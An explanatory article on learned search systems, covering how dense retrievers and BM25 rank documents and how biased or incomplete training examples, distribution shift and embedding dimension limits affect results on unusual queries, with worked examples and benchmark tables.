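# Learned search on unusual queries: reliability and the effect of biased training examples

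## How learned search works and where its training examples come from

A search system compares a query with a collection of documents and returns the documents in order of estimated relevance. For decades, engineers wrote the rule for estimating relevance by hand, usually basing it on a count of the words the query and document shared. In a learned search system, developers instead fit the ranking to examples of queries paired with documents that were marked as relevant by people, by other models or on the basis of click records. Web search engines, online shops, legal and medical databases, and chat assistants that look things up before answering now widely use learned rankings, often alongside the older formulas.

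Training examples never cover everything people search for. Some languages have few annotators, some subjects draw few searches, and in most collections some relevant documents are unlabeled. A learned system may do very well on queries that resemble its examples and badly on others, and because the same model serves everyone, it tends to repeat its mistakes on similar queries. This hardly matters to someone picking a restaurant, but it matters a great deal to a lawyer who has to produce every document on a subject or a reviewer gathering all the trials of a drug. In *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey of how such systems fail, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count medical and financial search among the safety-critical uses.

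### One query from start to finish

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, use the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" to show a difficulty that search systems face. A passage that answers it describes the actor Sala Baker and "the villain Sauron" but doesn't contain the words "bad guy". They searched the English Wikipedia of December 2018, split into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each.

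Comparing the question closely with 21 million passages would take too long, so most systems work in two stages. First-stage retrieval uses a fast method to cut the collection to a short list, and a slower model then reorders that list.

The cheap method may be BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula. It adds up a contribution from each query word that the document contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, repeats of a word bring less and less, and long documents get a discount because they contain more words of every kind:

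$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times word $t$ occurs in document $d$, $|d|$ is the document's length, and avgdl is the average document length in the collection. The weight $\text{IDF}(t)$ is larger for words that appear in fewer documents. A common version is $\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)$, where $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $n_t$ is the number that contain $t$. The constant $k_1$ controls the effect of repeated words, and $b$ controls the effect of document length. Karpukhin and colleagues set $k_1=0.9$ and $b=0.4$. With those values, ten occurrences of a word in a document of average length add about 1.7 times as much to the score as one occurrence.

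For the Sauron question, "bad" and "guy" add nothing to the score of the Sala Baker passage. "Lord" and "rings" do, but they add as much to any other passage about the films. BM25 typically fails in this way when the query and document use different words for the same thing. But it needs no example queries (developers tune the two constants and little else), so searching for a part number that nobody has ever typed before works as well as searching for a famous name, provided the right document contains the number.

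A dense retriever attacks the wording problem. One neural network, the query encoder $E_Q$, turns the query into a list of numbers, a vector, and a document encoder $E_D$ does the same for each document. The score is the dot product of the two, which means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results:

$$s(q,d)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_D(d)$$

In the system that Karpukhin and colleagues built, each vector has 768 entries. Suitable training can give "bad guy" and "villain" similar vectors although they share no word. The method is fast because the document vectors do not depend on the query. The operator computes all 21 million once and stores them in an index, then at search time encodes only the question and finds the document vectors nearest to it. However, everything a document contains has to fit into one vector, so fine detail is lost.

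Many systems run both methods. Karpukhin and colleagues pooled the top 2,000 passages from each and ranked them by the BM25 score plus 1.1 times the dot product. Whether this helped depended on the questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the top 20 passages contained an answer for 59.1% of questions with BM25, 78.4% with the dense retriever and 76.6% with the mixture, so adding the keyword score slightly worsened the results.

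The short list then goes to a reranker, a model that takes the query and one candidate together as a single text and scores the pair. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, explain that the model can relate every query word to every document word, and so pick up negation and exact matches that the single vectors lose. But nobody can compute its scores in advance, and running it on the whole Wikipedia collection would take 21 million passes per question, so it scores only the short list. No reranker can therefore recover a relevant document that first-stage retrieval misses.

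In many products, the last step is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from the top documents. Google's system is one example of how these parts fit together. Its ranking began in the style of BM25 and now combines more than 100 signals, some hand-made and some learned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), an exhibit from the antitrust case over Google's search business. One of the learned signals, RankEmbed, is a dense retriever that uses dot products. The same notes cite Google's FastSearch product, which supplies documents to the Gemini chat app, as evidence of RankEmbed's quality. Someone who reads only the chat answer has no lower-ranked results to scroll through, so a document that retrieval missed is hard to notice.

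### Training by contrast

The two encoders of a dense retriever usually start out as copies of a general language model (BERT, in the system of Karpukhin and colleagues). At that point their dot products are a poor guide to relevance. Contrastive training fixes this by showing the model a query $q$, one relevant document $d^+$ (the positive) and $n$ documents that count as irrelevant, $d^-_1,\dots,d^-_n$ (the negatives), and then adjusting the encoders to reduce the loss

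$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,d^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s(q,d^-_j)}}$$

The fraction is a softmax, which turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The loss is small when the positive's share is close to 1.

Suppose the positive document scores 2 and two negatives score 1 and 0. Their shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.41. Training pulls the positive's score up with a force equal to the share it still lacks, 0.33, and pushes each negative's score down with a force equal to that negative's share. The negative closer to the query therefore gets nearly three times the push of the other. Negatives this close to the query are called hard negatives, and the model learns most from them.

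Nearly any passage in the collection could serve as a negative, so finding good ones takes some ingenuity. Karpukhin and colleagues processed questions in batches of 128 and used the positives of the other 127 questions as negatives for each one. This took little extra computation because the batch already contained their vectors. They also added one hard negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer, and shared these across the batch. Each question therefore had 255 negatives (127 plus 128), the total that *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) gives. Later methods let the half-trained retriever search the collection and use its own wrong results as negatives. Shah and colleagues note that, if BM25 is the only source of hard negatives, the model can memorise BM25's particular biases.

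All of this depends on the negatives being irrelevant, and in most cases nobody has checked. Karpukhin and colleagues treat every passage without a positive mark as irrelevant by default. *SimANS* (2022), a paper on choosing negatives, makes the same assumption and defines the negatives as the whole collection minus the marked documents. A relevant document that nobody marked is a false negative, and MS MARCO, a widely used public collection of web-search questions, contains many. Such a document tends to resemble the query, so it scores high and the loss pushes it away strongly, exactly as it would a good hard negative.

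The loss is also computed only over training queries. If the training set has no questions in a particular language, nothing in this stage of training pulls the right documents towards questions in that language. Shah and colleagues write, "A representation model learns to distinguish only what it is explicitly forced to differentiate." That is a little too strong, because the underlying language model has already learned a good deal from general text. Karpukhin and colleagues found that 1,000 example questions from Natural Questions were enough to beat BM25 on other questions from the same set, which would hardly be possible if the model had to learn everything from the training pairs. But those questions all came from one source, and only tests on other queries can show how far the inherited knowledge extends.

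### Where the examples come from

Human labels are the oldest source of training examples. For Natural Questions, annotators took real Google queries and marked the answers in Wikipedia articles. Human labels tend to leave out relevant documents that annotators were never shown, as well as languages and specialist fields for which a project hired no annotators.

Some training data treated as human-labelled is partly selected by software, which leaves gaps. Three of the five question sets that Karpukhin and colleagues used came with answers but without suitable passages. To get a positive example for each question, they ran BM25 and took the highest-ranked passage containing the answer. If none of the top 100 contained it, they dropped the question. Based on their before-and-after counts, this removed 23% of the training questions in TriviaQA, 28% in WebQuestions and 17% in CuratedTREC. Some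 of those questions may have had no answer anywhere in the collection. But this filter is most likely to drop questions that share few words with the passages that answer them, and those are the questions dense retrievers are meant to handle.

Clicks are far cheaper, and large search engines have a great many of them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) said in its remedies ruling in the Google antitrust case that Google logs the text and language of the query, the user's location and device, the results on the page, and what the user clicked, hovered over or came back from. Google trained RankEmbed on part of 70 days of these logs and on scores from human raters. The notes of the call with Nayak describe a sample from a single month, but the two accounts may refer to different versions of the model. According to the court, RankEmbed used a hundredth of the data of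 earlier ranking models and gave better results. Clicks tend to leave out documents that the system never displayed and queries that few people type, and they favour results already near the top of the page, an effect known as position bias.

Language models are the newest source of training examples. A model can read a document and write a query that the document would answer, or it can judge whether a given query and document match. *Noisy Self-Training with Synthetic Queries for Dense Retrieval* (2023) trains a dense retriever on machine-written queries. Shah and colleagues describe the second approach, using a language model or a strong reranker to find false negatives among the hard negatives. Queries written from a document tend to leave out the misspellings, vague requests and mismatched vocabulary of people who have not seen the answer yet. Human annotators have the same problem when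 they write from a document. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, people wrote questions about a paragraph in front of them, and Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that the resulting overlap in wording is one reason BM25 does so well on it.

### Three meanings of "unusual"

People who worry about unusual queries may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

A query may be unusual because it is rare in search traffic. Search engineers call the few queries that very many people ask "head queries", and the enormous number that people ask rarely or once "tail queries". Trial slides from the U.S. Department of Justice give "United Airlines" as an example of a head query.

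A query is out of distribution if it is unlike the training examples, regardless of how often people ask it. Liu and colleagues define a system as robust to such queries if its average score on test queries from a new source is close to its average score on test queries from the same source as its training data.

A query may also come from an under-represented language, group or subject, meaning one whose share of the training examples is smaller than its share of the searches the system has to serve. Even a group that makes up half of all users can be under-represented in this sense.

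A query can be rare, out of distribution or under-represented without being all three. Suppose a regulator approves a new drug on Monday and by Wednesday a million people have searched for its name. The name is now a head query, but it is out of distribution for a model whose training data end in the previous year. "Where was the 8th Dalai Lama born?", another example from Karpukhin and colleagues, is presumably a rare question, but it should be easy because training sets contain many questions about where people were born. If Spanish accounts for 20% of a service's searches but only 10% of its ten million training examples, it is under-represented, yet the model has a million Spanish examples and may handle the language well. Chess moves pasted into the search box might make up one in a million of both searches and examples. They are represented in proportion to their use, but the model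 has only ten examples to learn from, which is very few.

Ordinary-looking queries can be out of distribution. Karpukhin and colleagues trained one retriever on four question sets, leaving out SQuAD, and then tested it on SQuAD. The SQuAD questions are in plain English and about Wikipedia articles, like many in the training data. The retriever found an answer in its top 20 passages for 51.6% of them, compared with 68.8% for BM25. On Natural Questions, the same retriever reached 79.4%, compared with 59.1% for BM25. A retriever trained on SQuAD itself reached 63.2% on SQuAD, still below BM25, so the unfamiliar source explains only part of the shortfall. The drop from 63.2% to 51.6% is the fairest estimate of the mismatch's effect.

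Confusing rare queries with unfamiliar ones also makes evidence look contradictory when it may not be. The District Court, citing testimony by Nayak, found that RankEmbed particularly helped Google with long-tail queries. Notes of Nayak's January 2025 call describe the same model as high in quality on common queries but liable to perform poorly on tail queries. These accounts can both be true, because a dense retriever may beat keyword matching on tail queries and still do worse on them than on common ones. The tail also includes both questions about the Dalai Lama and chess moves, and neither document gives figures that would separate these two kinds of query.

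Different parts of a system are also sensitive to different kinds of unusualness. Navboost, another Google signal, is essentially a very large table of which results users clicked for which queries over the past 13 months. It can't help with a query that nobody typed in that time, however ordinary the wording. A dense retriever can handle a new query if it resembles earlier ones. BM25 only needs the query and the document to share words, so it doesn't matter whether the query is new or resembles earlier ones.

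### Scoring a ranking, and what an average can hide

Suppose the collection holds five passages for the Sauron question, and two of them answer it. Ranking A puts the relevant passages in positions 1 and 4, and ranking B puts them in positions 2 and 3.

Recall is the share of relevant documents that the search finds, and recall@3 counts only the first three results. Ranking A has one of the two relevant passages in its top three, so its recall@3 is 0.5. Ranking B has both, so its recall@3 is 1.

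The measure that most research papers report, nDCG, rewards placing relevant documents high. Each result earns its relevance grade (here 1 or 0) divided by a discount that grows with its position $i$:

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{i}\frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

A relevant passage is worth 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.50 in third and 0.43 in fourth. Dividing the total by the highest possible total, which is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63 with two relevant passages, gives a score between 0 and 1. The usual version, nDCG@10, counts only the first ten results.

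| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the relevant passages | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| Recall@3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| DCG | 1.43 | 1.13 |
| nDCG | 0.88 | 0.69 |

Which ranking scores higher depends on which of the two measures is used. nDCG is higher for A, which suits someone who wants one good answer at the top. B is better for someone who reads three results and must not miss anything. Karpukhin and colleagues measured whether at least one of the top $k$ passages contains the answer, and both rankings get a perfect score on that measure at $k=3$.

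Papers then average the score over all test queries, which can hide a system's failure for a whole group of users. For example, a system might score 0.75 on each of 100 queries, while a new version scores 0.80 on 95 of them and 0 on the other five. The average rises from 0.75 to 0.76, so the new version looks like an improvement, even though it returns nothing useful for five of the queries. This may be bad luck if those five are spread at random over subjects and languages, but if they are all in the same language, the system has stopped working for that language's speakers.

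Liu and colleagues treat this as a kind of robustness separate from robustness to unfamiliar queries, and propose measuring it by the variance of the scores across queries. In the example, the variance rises from 0 to about 0.03. Real queries differ so much in difficulty that a change of this size could easily go unnoticed. It seems more direct to count the queries that score below some minimum and look at what they have in common.

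Even that works only if the test set contains such queries. Developers commonly draw test queries from the same source as the training queries, so a language missing from one will probably be missing from the other. In the example above, the new version would then have scored 0.80. Sampling randomly from live traffic is fairer, but a sample of 100 queries can still miss a rare language. If a language accounts for 1% of searches, the chance of missing it is about 37%.

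## What theory says about learning from incomplete examples

Averaging can hide a failing group in training as well as in testing. Suppose the training queries fall into groups, such as languages or subjects. The quantity that training reduces is then a weighted sum:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_g p_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the training examples, and $L_g$ is the average loss on that group.

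### A small group in a large sum

Suppose 98% of the examples are in English and 2% in Welsh, and training could end at either of two models.

| | English loss | Welsh loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 |
| Model B | 0.35 | 2.40 | 0.391 |

Model B has the lower total, so training that minimizes the total produces Model B. Its worse Welsh results add 0.040 to the total, but its better English results subtract 0.049. A contrastive loss of 0.40 means the relevant document gets 67% of the softmax probability. Model B raises this share to 70% for a typical English query and lowers it to 9% for a typical Welsh one.

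This trade only arises if the model can't do well on both groups at once. A model with more capacity (roughly, more parameters to adjust) might reach a loss of 0.35 on English and 0.40 on Welsh, for a total of 0.351, which is lower than for either A or B. In general, if one setting of the parameters gives every group its lowest possible loss, it also minimises the weighted sum for any positive weights.

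A large model may still learn the small group late. An example's pull on the model is the share that its relevant document still lacks. At model B, the English examples therefore have a combined pull of about 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.29, and the Welsh examples have 0.02 × 0.91 = 0.018, about one-sixteenth as much. Once the English share reaches 99%, the English pull drops to about 0.01 and the Welsh examples pull harder than the English ones. If a developer stops training before then, the model will still handle Welsh queries badly.

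How much the groups have in common also matters. Suppose a model has a single parameter, and each group's loss is the squared distance between that parameter and the group's best setting. The best setting for English is 1. If it is also 1 for Welsh, training on English alone gets Welsh right. If it is −1 for Welsh, and the examples are 98% English and 2% Welsh, the average loss is lowest at 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96, where the English loss is 0.0016 and the Welsh loss is 3.84. Real models fall between these two cases. A language model that already gives the Welsh and English words for "hospital" similar vectors starts out closer to the first case.

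Even a model with enough capacity to fit its training queries can fail to handle new ones. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) further trained two existing dense retrievers on BRIGHT, a set of complex questions whose relevant documents often share few words with them. The larger retriever reached an average recall of 98% on the training queries but 25% on held-out queries from the same categories. Giving a group of queries more weight would do little in such a case, because the group's training loss is presumably already close to zero and would stay small even if multiplied by ten.

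### When the queries change

Distribution shift means that the queries a system serves, or the right answers to them, differ from those in its training data. In the simplest form, covariate shift, only the mix of queries changes. Welsh queries might make up 2% of the training examples and 20% of the searches, while each query's relevant documents stay the same. In concept shift, the documents relevant to a query change. For example, last year's page on income tax rates is no longer the right result for "income tax rates".

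Developers can correct for covariate shift by weighting each training example by how much more common its kind of query is in use:

$$w(q)=\frac{P_{\text{use}}(q)}{P_{\text{train}}(q)}$$

The weighted average loss over the training queries then equals the unweighted average loss over the queries in use, because $P_{\text{train}}$ cancels. In the example, each Welsh query gets a weight of 10 and each English query gets a weight of 0.8/0.98, or about 0.82.

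The cancellation requires every kind of query that people will ask to have some chance of appearing in training, which statisticians call the overlap condition. If the training data contain no Welsh at all, the weight has zero in the denominator, and no weighting of English examples can take the place of the missing ones. (A model might still do well in Welsh because of what the languages share, but reweighting won't be the reason.)

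Even with overlap, large weights make the weighted average noisier. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, of which 200 are Welsh. A standard formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives about 3,770, so the weighted average is roughly as noisy as a plain average over 3,770 examples. A wrong label on a Welsh query also shifts the average about twelve times as much as one on an English query.

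The best-known general result on distribution shift comes from Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. It concerns a classifier $h$ that sorts items into two classes, for example query-document pairs into relevant and irrelevant:

$$\epsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)+\lambda$$

The left side is the classifier's error rate on the target $T$, the data it will classify in use. The first term on the right, $\epsilon_S(h)$, is its error rate on the source $S$, the kind of data it learned from.

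The middle term measures the difference between source and target data using $\mathcal{H}$, the set of classifiers that the training method could produce. Any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree at some rate on source data and at some rate on target data. The middle term is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs, and $d$ is twice that gap.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. It is large when no one rule suits both, as can happen under concept shift. (Estimating the middle term from samples adds an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

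If the source error is 5%, the middle term 0.30 and $\lambda$ 0.04, the target error is at most 39%, but it may well be 4%, so a large bound doesn't predict failure. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains two classifiers that agree on every English query and disagree on every Welsh one, the middle term is 1 and the bound is at least 100%. Any classifier satisfies that bound, including one that works perfectly in Welsh. Neural networks are flexible enough that this must be common.

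The bound is more useful as a list of conditions that together make transfer safe. Even then, a developer can't measure $\lambda$ without labelled target examples, which are usually missing, and a guarantee about two-class errors doesn't apply directly to rankings.

### Labels lost at random and labels lost by a pattern

Missing labels are a separate problem from missing queries. How much harm they do depends more on which labels are missing than on how many.

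A document $d$ is relevant to a query with probability $r(d)$ and, if relevant, is labeled with probability $e(d)$. If annotators never mark an irrelevant document as relevant, $d$ gets a positive label in the training data at the rate $e(d)\,r(d)$. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, studied the case where $e(d)$ is the same for all documents. The rate is then proportional to $r(d)$, so a model that learns it ranks the documents in the right order, even if most labels are missing.

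The order can flip once the labelling rate varies. Suppose document X is relevant with probability 0.8 and document Y with probability 0.5.

| | X | Y | Order in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| True relevance | 0.80 | 0.50 | X first |
| Observed, both labelled at rate 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.15 | X first |
| Observed, X labelled at 0.3 and Y at 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.30 | Y first |

The flip happens whenever the ratio of the labelling rates (here 0.6/0.3 = 2) exceeds the ratio of the true relevances (0.8/0.5 = 1.6). This could happen in search if annotators judge only the documents that BM25 retrieves, because a document that repeats the words of the query then gets a label more often than one that answers it in other words. The positives that Karpukhin and colleagues picked using BM25 carry the same risk.

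More data of the same kind makes this worse. With 100 training examples each of X and Y, sampling noise still produces the correct order about one time in six, but with 10,000 of each, the wrong order is practically certain.

If the labelling rates are known, dividing by them corrects the bias, since 0.24/0.3 = 0.8 and 0.30/0.6 = 0.5. But the rates are rarely known, and with click logs it may not be possible to separate them from relevance. The correction also fails when a rate is zero, so the overlap condition applies to documents too.

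A constant labelling rate is also hard to maintain in contrastive training. Even if annotators missed relevant documents purely at random, the choice of negatives would affect some of the missed documents more than others. Shah and colleagues point out that false negatives are likely among the other documents in a batch when the batch is large or the subject narrow. Suppose one passage in 1,000 of a specialist medical collection is relevant to a typical query. The chance of at least one false negative is about 12% among 127 in-batch negatives and 98% among 4,095. In a general web collection, where the proportion might be one in a million, the chance among 4,095 negatives is only 0.4%. The same training method can therefore do more harm in a specialist field than in general search.

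### Sets of results that one vector cannot reach

The number of dimensions a dense retriever uses also limits which sets of documents it can return, whatever examples it is trained on. Suppose four documents sit on a circle at north, east, south and west, a query is a direction, and the top two results are the two documents nearest to that direction. A query pointing between north and east returns those two, but no query returns north and south together, because east or west is always nearer than one of them. East and west can't be returned together either, so two of the six possible pairs are out of reach, however well the query encoder has learned. With a third dimension, the four documents can sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, and all six pairs become reachable.

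Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, turned this idea into a bound. They take $n$ documents with vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions and require that, for every possible set of $k$ documents, some query vector scores all $k$ above all the others by a gap of at least $2\gamma$. This is possible only if

$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

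The proof is a packing argument. Two queries that return different sets must lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, or the gaps could not both hold. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Comparing volumes limits the number of balls, and there must be one for each of the $\binom{n}{k}$ sets.

For a million documents and a gap of 0.2, the formula gives a minimum of 12 dimensions for sets of two, 52 for sets of ten, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Weller and colleagues compare these minimums with current vectors, which mostly have under 1,000 dimensions in web-scale search and up to about 4,096 in research.

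The larger figures are correct as lower bounds, but they can wrongly suggest that long enough vectors would meet the requirement. *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, by Wang, Yin and colleagues, shows that in a large collection the gap can't exceed about $1/\sqrt{k}$ in any number of dimensions. For sets of 100 that limit is 0.1, half the gap that the calculation assumes, so neither 425 dimensions nor any larger number would be enough.

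Wang and colleagues find that if the right documents only need to come first, by any margin, the necessary dimension grows in proportion to $k$ and doesn't depend on the size of the collection. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies an older mathematical result to show that $2k+1$ dimensions are always enough, or five for sets of two.

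But the gaps can be very small. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the margin this kind of construction guarantees. For pairs from only 46 documents, that margin is about one part in a hundred million, below the usual precision of the numbers in a neural network. More encouragingly, the paper also shows that the best possible margin needs a dimension that grows like $k\log(n/k)$ for sets of $k$ documents chosen from $n$. For sets of ten, going from a million documents to a billion raises the required dimension by only about 60%.

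Weller and colleagues also ran an experiment without text, adjusting the query and document vectors directly so that every pair of documents would be the top two results for some query. They added documents until this failed, reaching 14 documents in five dimensions and 626 in 45. A curve fitted to the results suggests a limit of about four million documents at 1,024 dimensions, but that extrapolates more than twentyfold beyond the data. The result also depends on the training loss. In a similar experiment, Bangachev and colleagues found that a loss treating each query-document pair separately succeeded with far fewer dimensions than the standard contrastive loss.

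How much this matters depends on whether people search for arbitrary sets of documents. No one needs some combinations of unrelated documents, but "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", which Weller and colleagues cite from the QUEST set of test queries, joins documents that few other queries would put together. Unusual queries are more likely to call for such combinations. The theorem shows that some sets cannot be retrieved, but, as its authors acknowledge, it doesn't identify which kinds.

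### The LIMIT test

To test whether the problem occurs in real systems, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing just under 50 things the person likes. Its 1,000 queries are simple questions such as "Who likes quokkas?", and each has exactly two right answers. All the right answers come from the same 46 profiles, which can form 1,035 different pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 profiles.

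The table gives recall in percent. GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model, which keeps a vector for each word or word fragment instead of one for the whole text. It matches each query word to its closest document word and adds up the scores. The models below it in the table are dense retrievers.

| | 46 profiles, recall@2 | 50,000 profiles, recall@2 | 50,000 profiles, recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
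| BM25 | 97.8 | 85.7 | 93.6 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 83.5 | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| Promptriever | 54.3 | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| GritLM | 38.4 | 2.4 | 12.9 |
| Gemini Embed | 33.7 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| E5-Mistral | 29.5 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 Embed | 19.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 19.4 | 0.4 | 3.3 |

These scores are very low for such easy questions. The models' results on BEIR, a popular collection of search tests, showed no obvious relation to their results on LIMIT. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 profiles together with the queries, answered every query correctly, so the difficulty isn't in the text itself.

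BM25 does well because it effectively has one dimension for every word in the vocabulary, and LIMIT queries repeat words from the profiles. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked things in the small version of LIMIT with synonyms ("spectacles" for "glasses"), BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%. BM25 then scored below most of the dense retrievers.

### Is the dimension to blame?

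The theorem can't explain the failure, because the models in the table have at least 1,024 dimensions, and Weller and colleagues fitted the 46 profiles into 12 in their own text-free experiment. S and colleagues make the same objection with their figure of five. Weller and colleagues nonetheless attribute the failure mainly to the limited dimension, and longer vectors did score better.

Their alternative explanation is distribution shift, since long lists of unrelated likes are rare in ordinary text. If so, fine-tuning on similar examples should help, but experiments seem to conflict on whether it does. Weller and colleagues trained a model on examples with different liked things, and recall@10 rose from near zero to 2.8% at best. S and colleagues trained on a random part of the LIMIT queries and tested on the rest, where recall@10 rose from about 1% to 40%.

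Most of the 40% may come from a shortcut. With a random split, the right answers in both parts come from the same 46 profiles, so a model can learn to put those profiles first for every query. Picking ten of the 46 at random would give a recall@10 of 22%. The fine-tuned model's other scores fit this explanation. Its recall@50 was 100%, as it would be if all 46 profiles were in the top 50, while its recall@2 was only 12%. On a variant of LIMIT with simpler likes, the same model had no right answers in its top 100. Wikum and colleagues also used a random split, with a larger model, and got a recall@2 of 6.8% on held-out queries, compared with 4.3% for picking two of the 46 at random.

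Some training does seem to teach more than the shortcut. When S and colleagues trained on queries that each named two likes, recall@2 on the original LIMIT reached 28%. But fine-tuning on LIMIT lowered recall@100 on the MS MARCO web questions from 63% to 38%, while a multi-vector model lost only one percentage point on MS MARCO and answered the LIMIT test queries perfectly.

The number of wrong documents also matters. Promptriever's recall@2 drops from 54% on the small version to 3% on the full one, although the queries and their right answers are the same. S and colleagues found that the scores of irrelevant documents for a query roughly follow a bell curve. If the relevant document scores four standard deviations above the middle of that curve, about one irrelevant document in 32,000 beats it. This makes no difference among 46 documents, but in a collection of a million, about 30 irrelevant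 documents rank ahead of the relevant one. In a preliminary test on ordinary text, they added a million MS MARCO passages to SciFact, a collection of scientific papers, and a dense retriever's recall@10 dropped by roughly 20%. Testing a dense retriever on a small sample of a collection can therefore make it look much better than it will be on the full collection.

Wikum and colleagues separated the effects of geometry and learning more directly. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the known answers to calculate a vector for each query that ranked the right documents as high as possible. These vectors reached a recall of 95% or more on nearly all of the 20 datasets, while the query encoders, which worked from the query text, mostly stayed below 50%. This is good evidence that the document vectors are rarely the obstacle, but weaker evidence that a better encoder is within reach.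 With hundreds of dimensions and only one or two right answers, someone who knows the answers can nearly always find a vector that fits.

They also proved that, for some tasks, ordinary training can fail to find a good encoder even though one exists. In their artificial task, each document has a code of zeros and ones, and the query determines which code to look for. Each digit of that code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. Changing one word can flip many digits, so "waterproof insulated jacket" and "lightweight waterproof jacket" may call for entirely different documents. A small neural network can represent the correct rule. But if a learner uses the training data only through averages, the number of measurements it needs to do noticeably better than chance grows exponentially with the vocabulary. Under certain conditions, this result applies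 to standard training in small batches.

More examples wouldn't help such a learner, because the averages are almost the same whichever rule is correct. A method that examines the examples individually can find the rule by solving linear equations, using about two examples per vocabulary word. Wikum and colleagues call the task contrived, and nobody has shown that real queries behave like this. Still, the result rules out the general assumption that enough data will eventually fix any dense retriever.

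The dimension may matter more in searches with many relevant documents. $2k+1$ dimensions are always enough, which means 5 for a query with two right answers but 10,001 for a legal case with 5,000 relevant documents. Fewer may be enough in practice. However, *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs tasks in which ranking every relevant document above every irrelevant one requires single vectors of exponential size, while multi-vector models need only a modest size. Given the $2k+1$ result, these tasks must have enormous numbers of relevant documents. On ANDOR, the test that accompanies the proof, fine-tuning improved dense retrievers only marginally but multi-vector models substantially.

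TREC-COVID, a set of searches about the pandemic, was the clearest exception to the high ceilings that Wikum and colleagues measured, and it fits this pattern. Its median query has 529 relevant documents. Someone who wants only ten good papers out of the 529 needs far fewer dimensions than someone who wants them all. By the argument of S and colleagues, 21 would in principle be enough.

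## Tests on new subject areas and under-represented languages

The theory explains when a learned system can fail on unfamiliar queries, but measuring how often real systems fail requires tests. In a transfer test, researchers train a system on one population of queries, then score its rankings on queries and documents from another without further training. Papers usually call this zero-shot evaluation.

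A low score in such a test can mean that the new queries are unlike the training examples, or that they are hard for any system. Training a second copy of the system on the new population helps to distinguish the two causes, as it did with SQuAD. But that requires labelled examples, so most researchers instead compare the system with BM25, which isn't trained on queries and so isn't affected by such a mismatch. The comparison is useful, but BM25's score also varies with how many words the test queries share with their relevant documents.

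### BEIR and the early dense retrievers

Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) assembled the best-known transfer test, *BEIR*, from 18 existing datasets. The datasets include questions about COVID-19 research, financial questions, claims to check against Wikipedia, and forum questions that duplicate earlier ones. Most of the learned systems tested had been trained on MS MARCO. Each of the four dense retrievers had a lower average score than BM25.

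*A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev, 2026) reruns several of those early models alongside much newer ones, comparing 33 systems. It tests them on the 14 publicly available BEIR datasets and on LoTTE, a set of Stack Exchange questions on specialised subjects that general training data cover thinly.

The table shows selected results. MRR@10 is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result (or 0 if the top ten contain none), averaged over queries. Success@5 is the share of queries with a relevant document in the top five.

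| | MS MARCO, MRR@10 | BEIR, average nDCG@10 | BEIR datasets where it beats BM25 | LoTTE, Success@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.185 | 0.427 | | 0.477 |
| DPR (2020) | 0.106 | 0.251 | 1 of 14 | 0.279 |
| ANCE (2021) | 0.275 | 0.399 | 7 of 14 | 0.567 |
| TAS-B (2021) | 0.340 | 0.427 | 8 of 14 | 0.572 |
| RepLLaMA (2024) | 0.399 | 0.534 | 13 of 14 | 0.762 |
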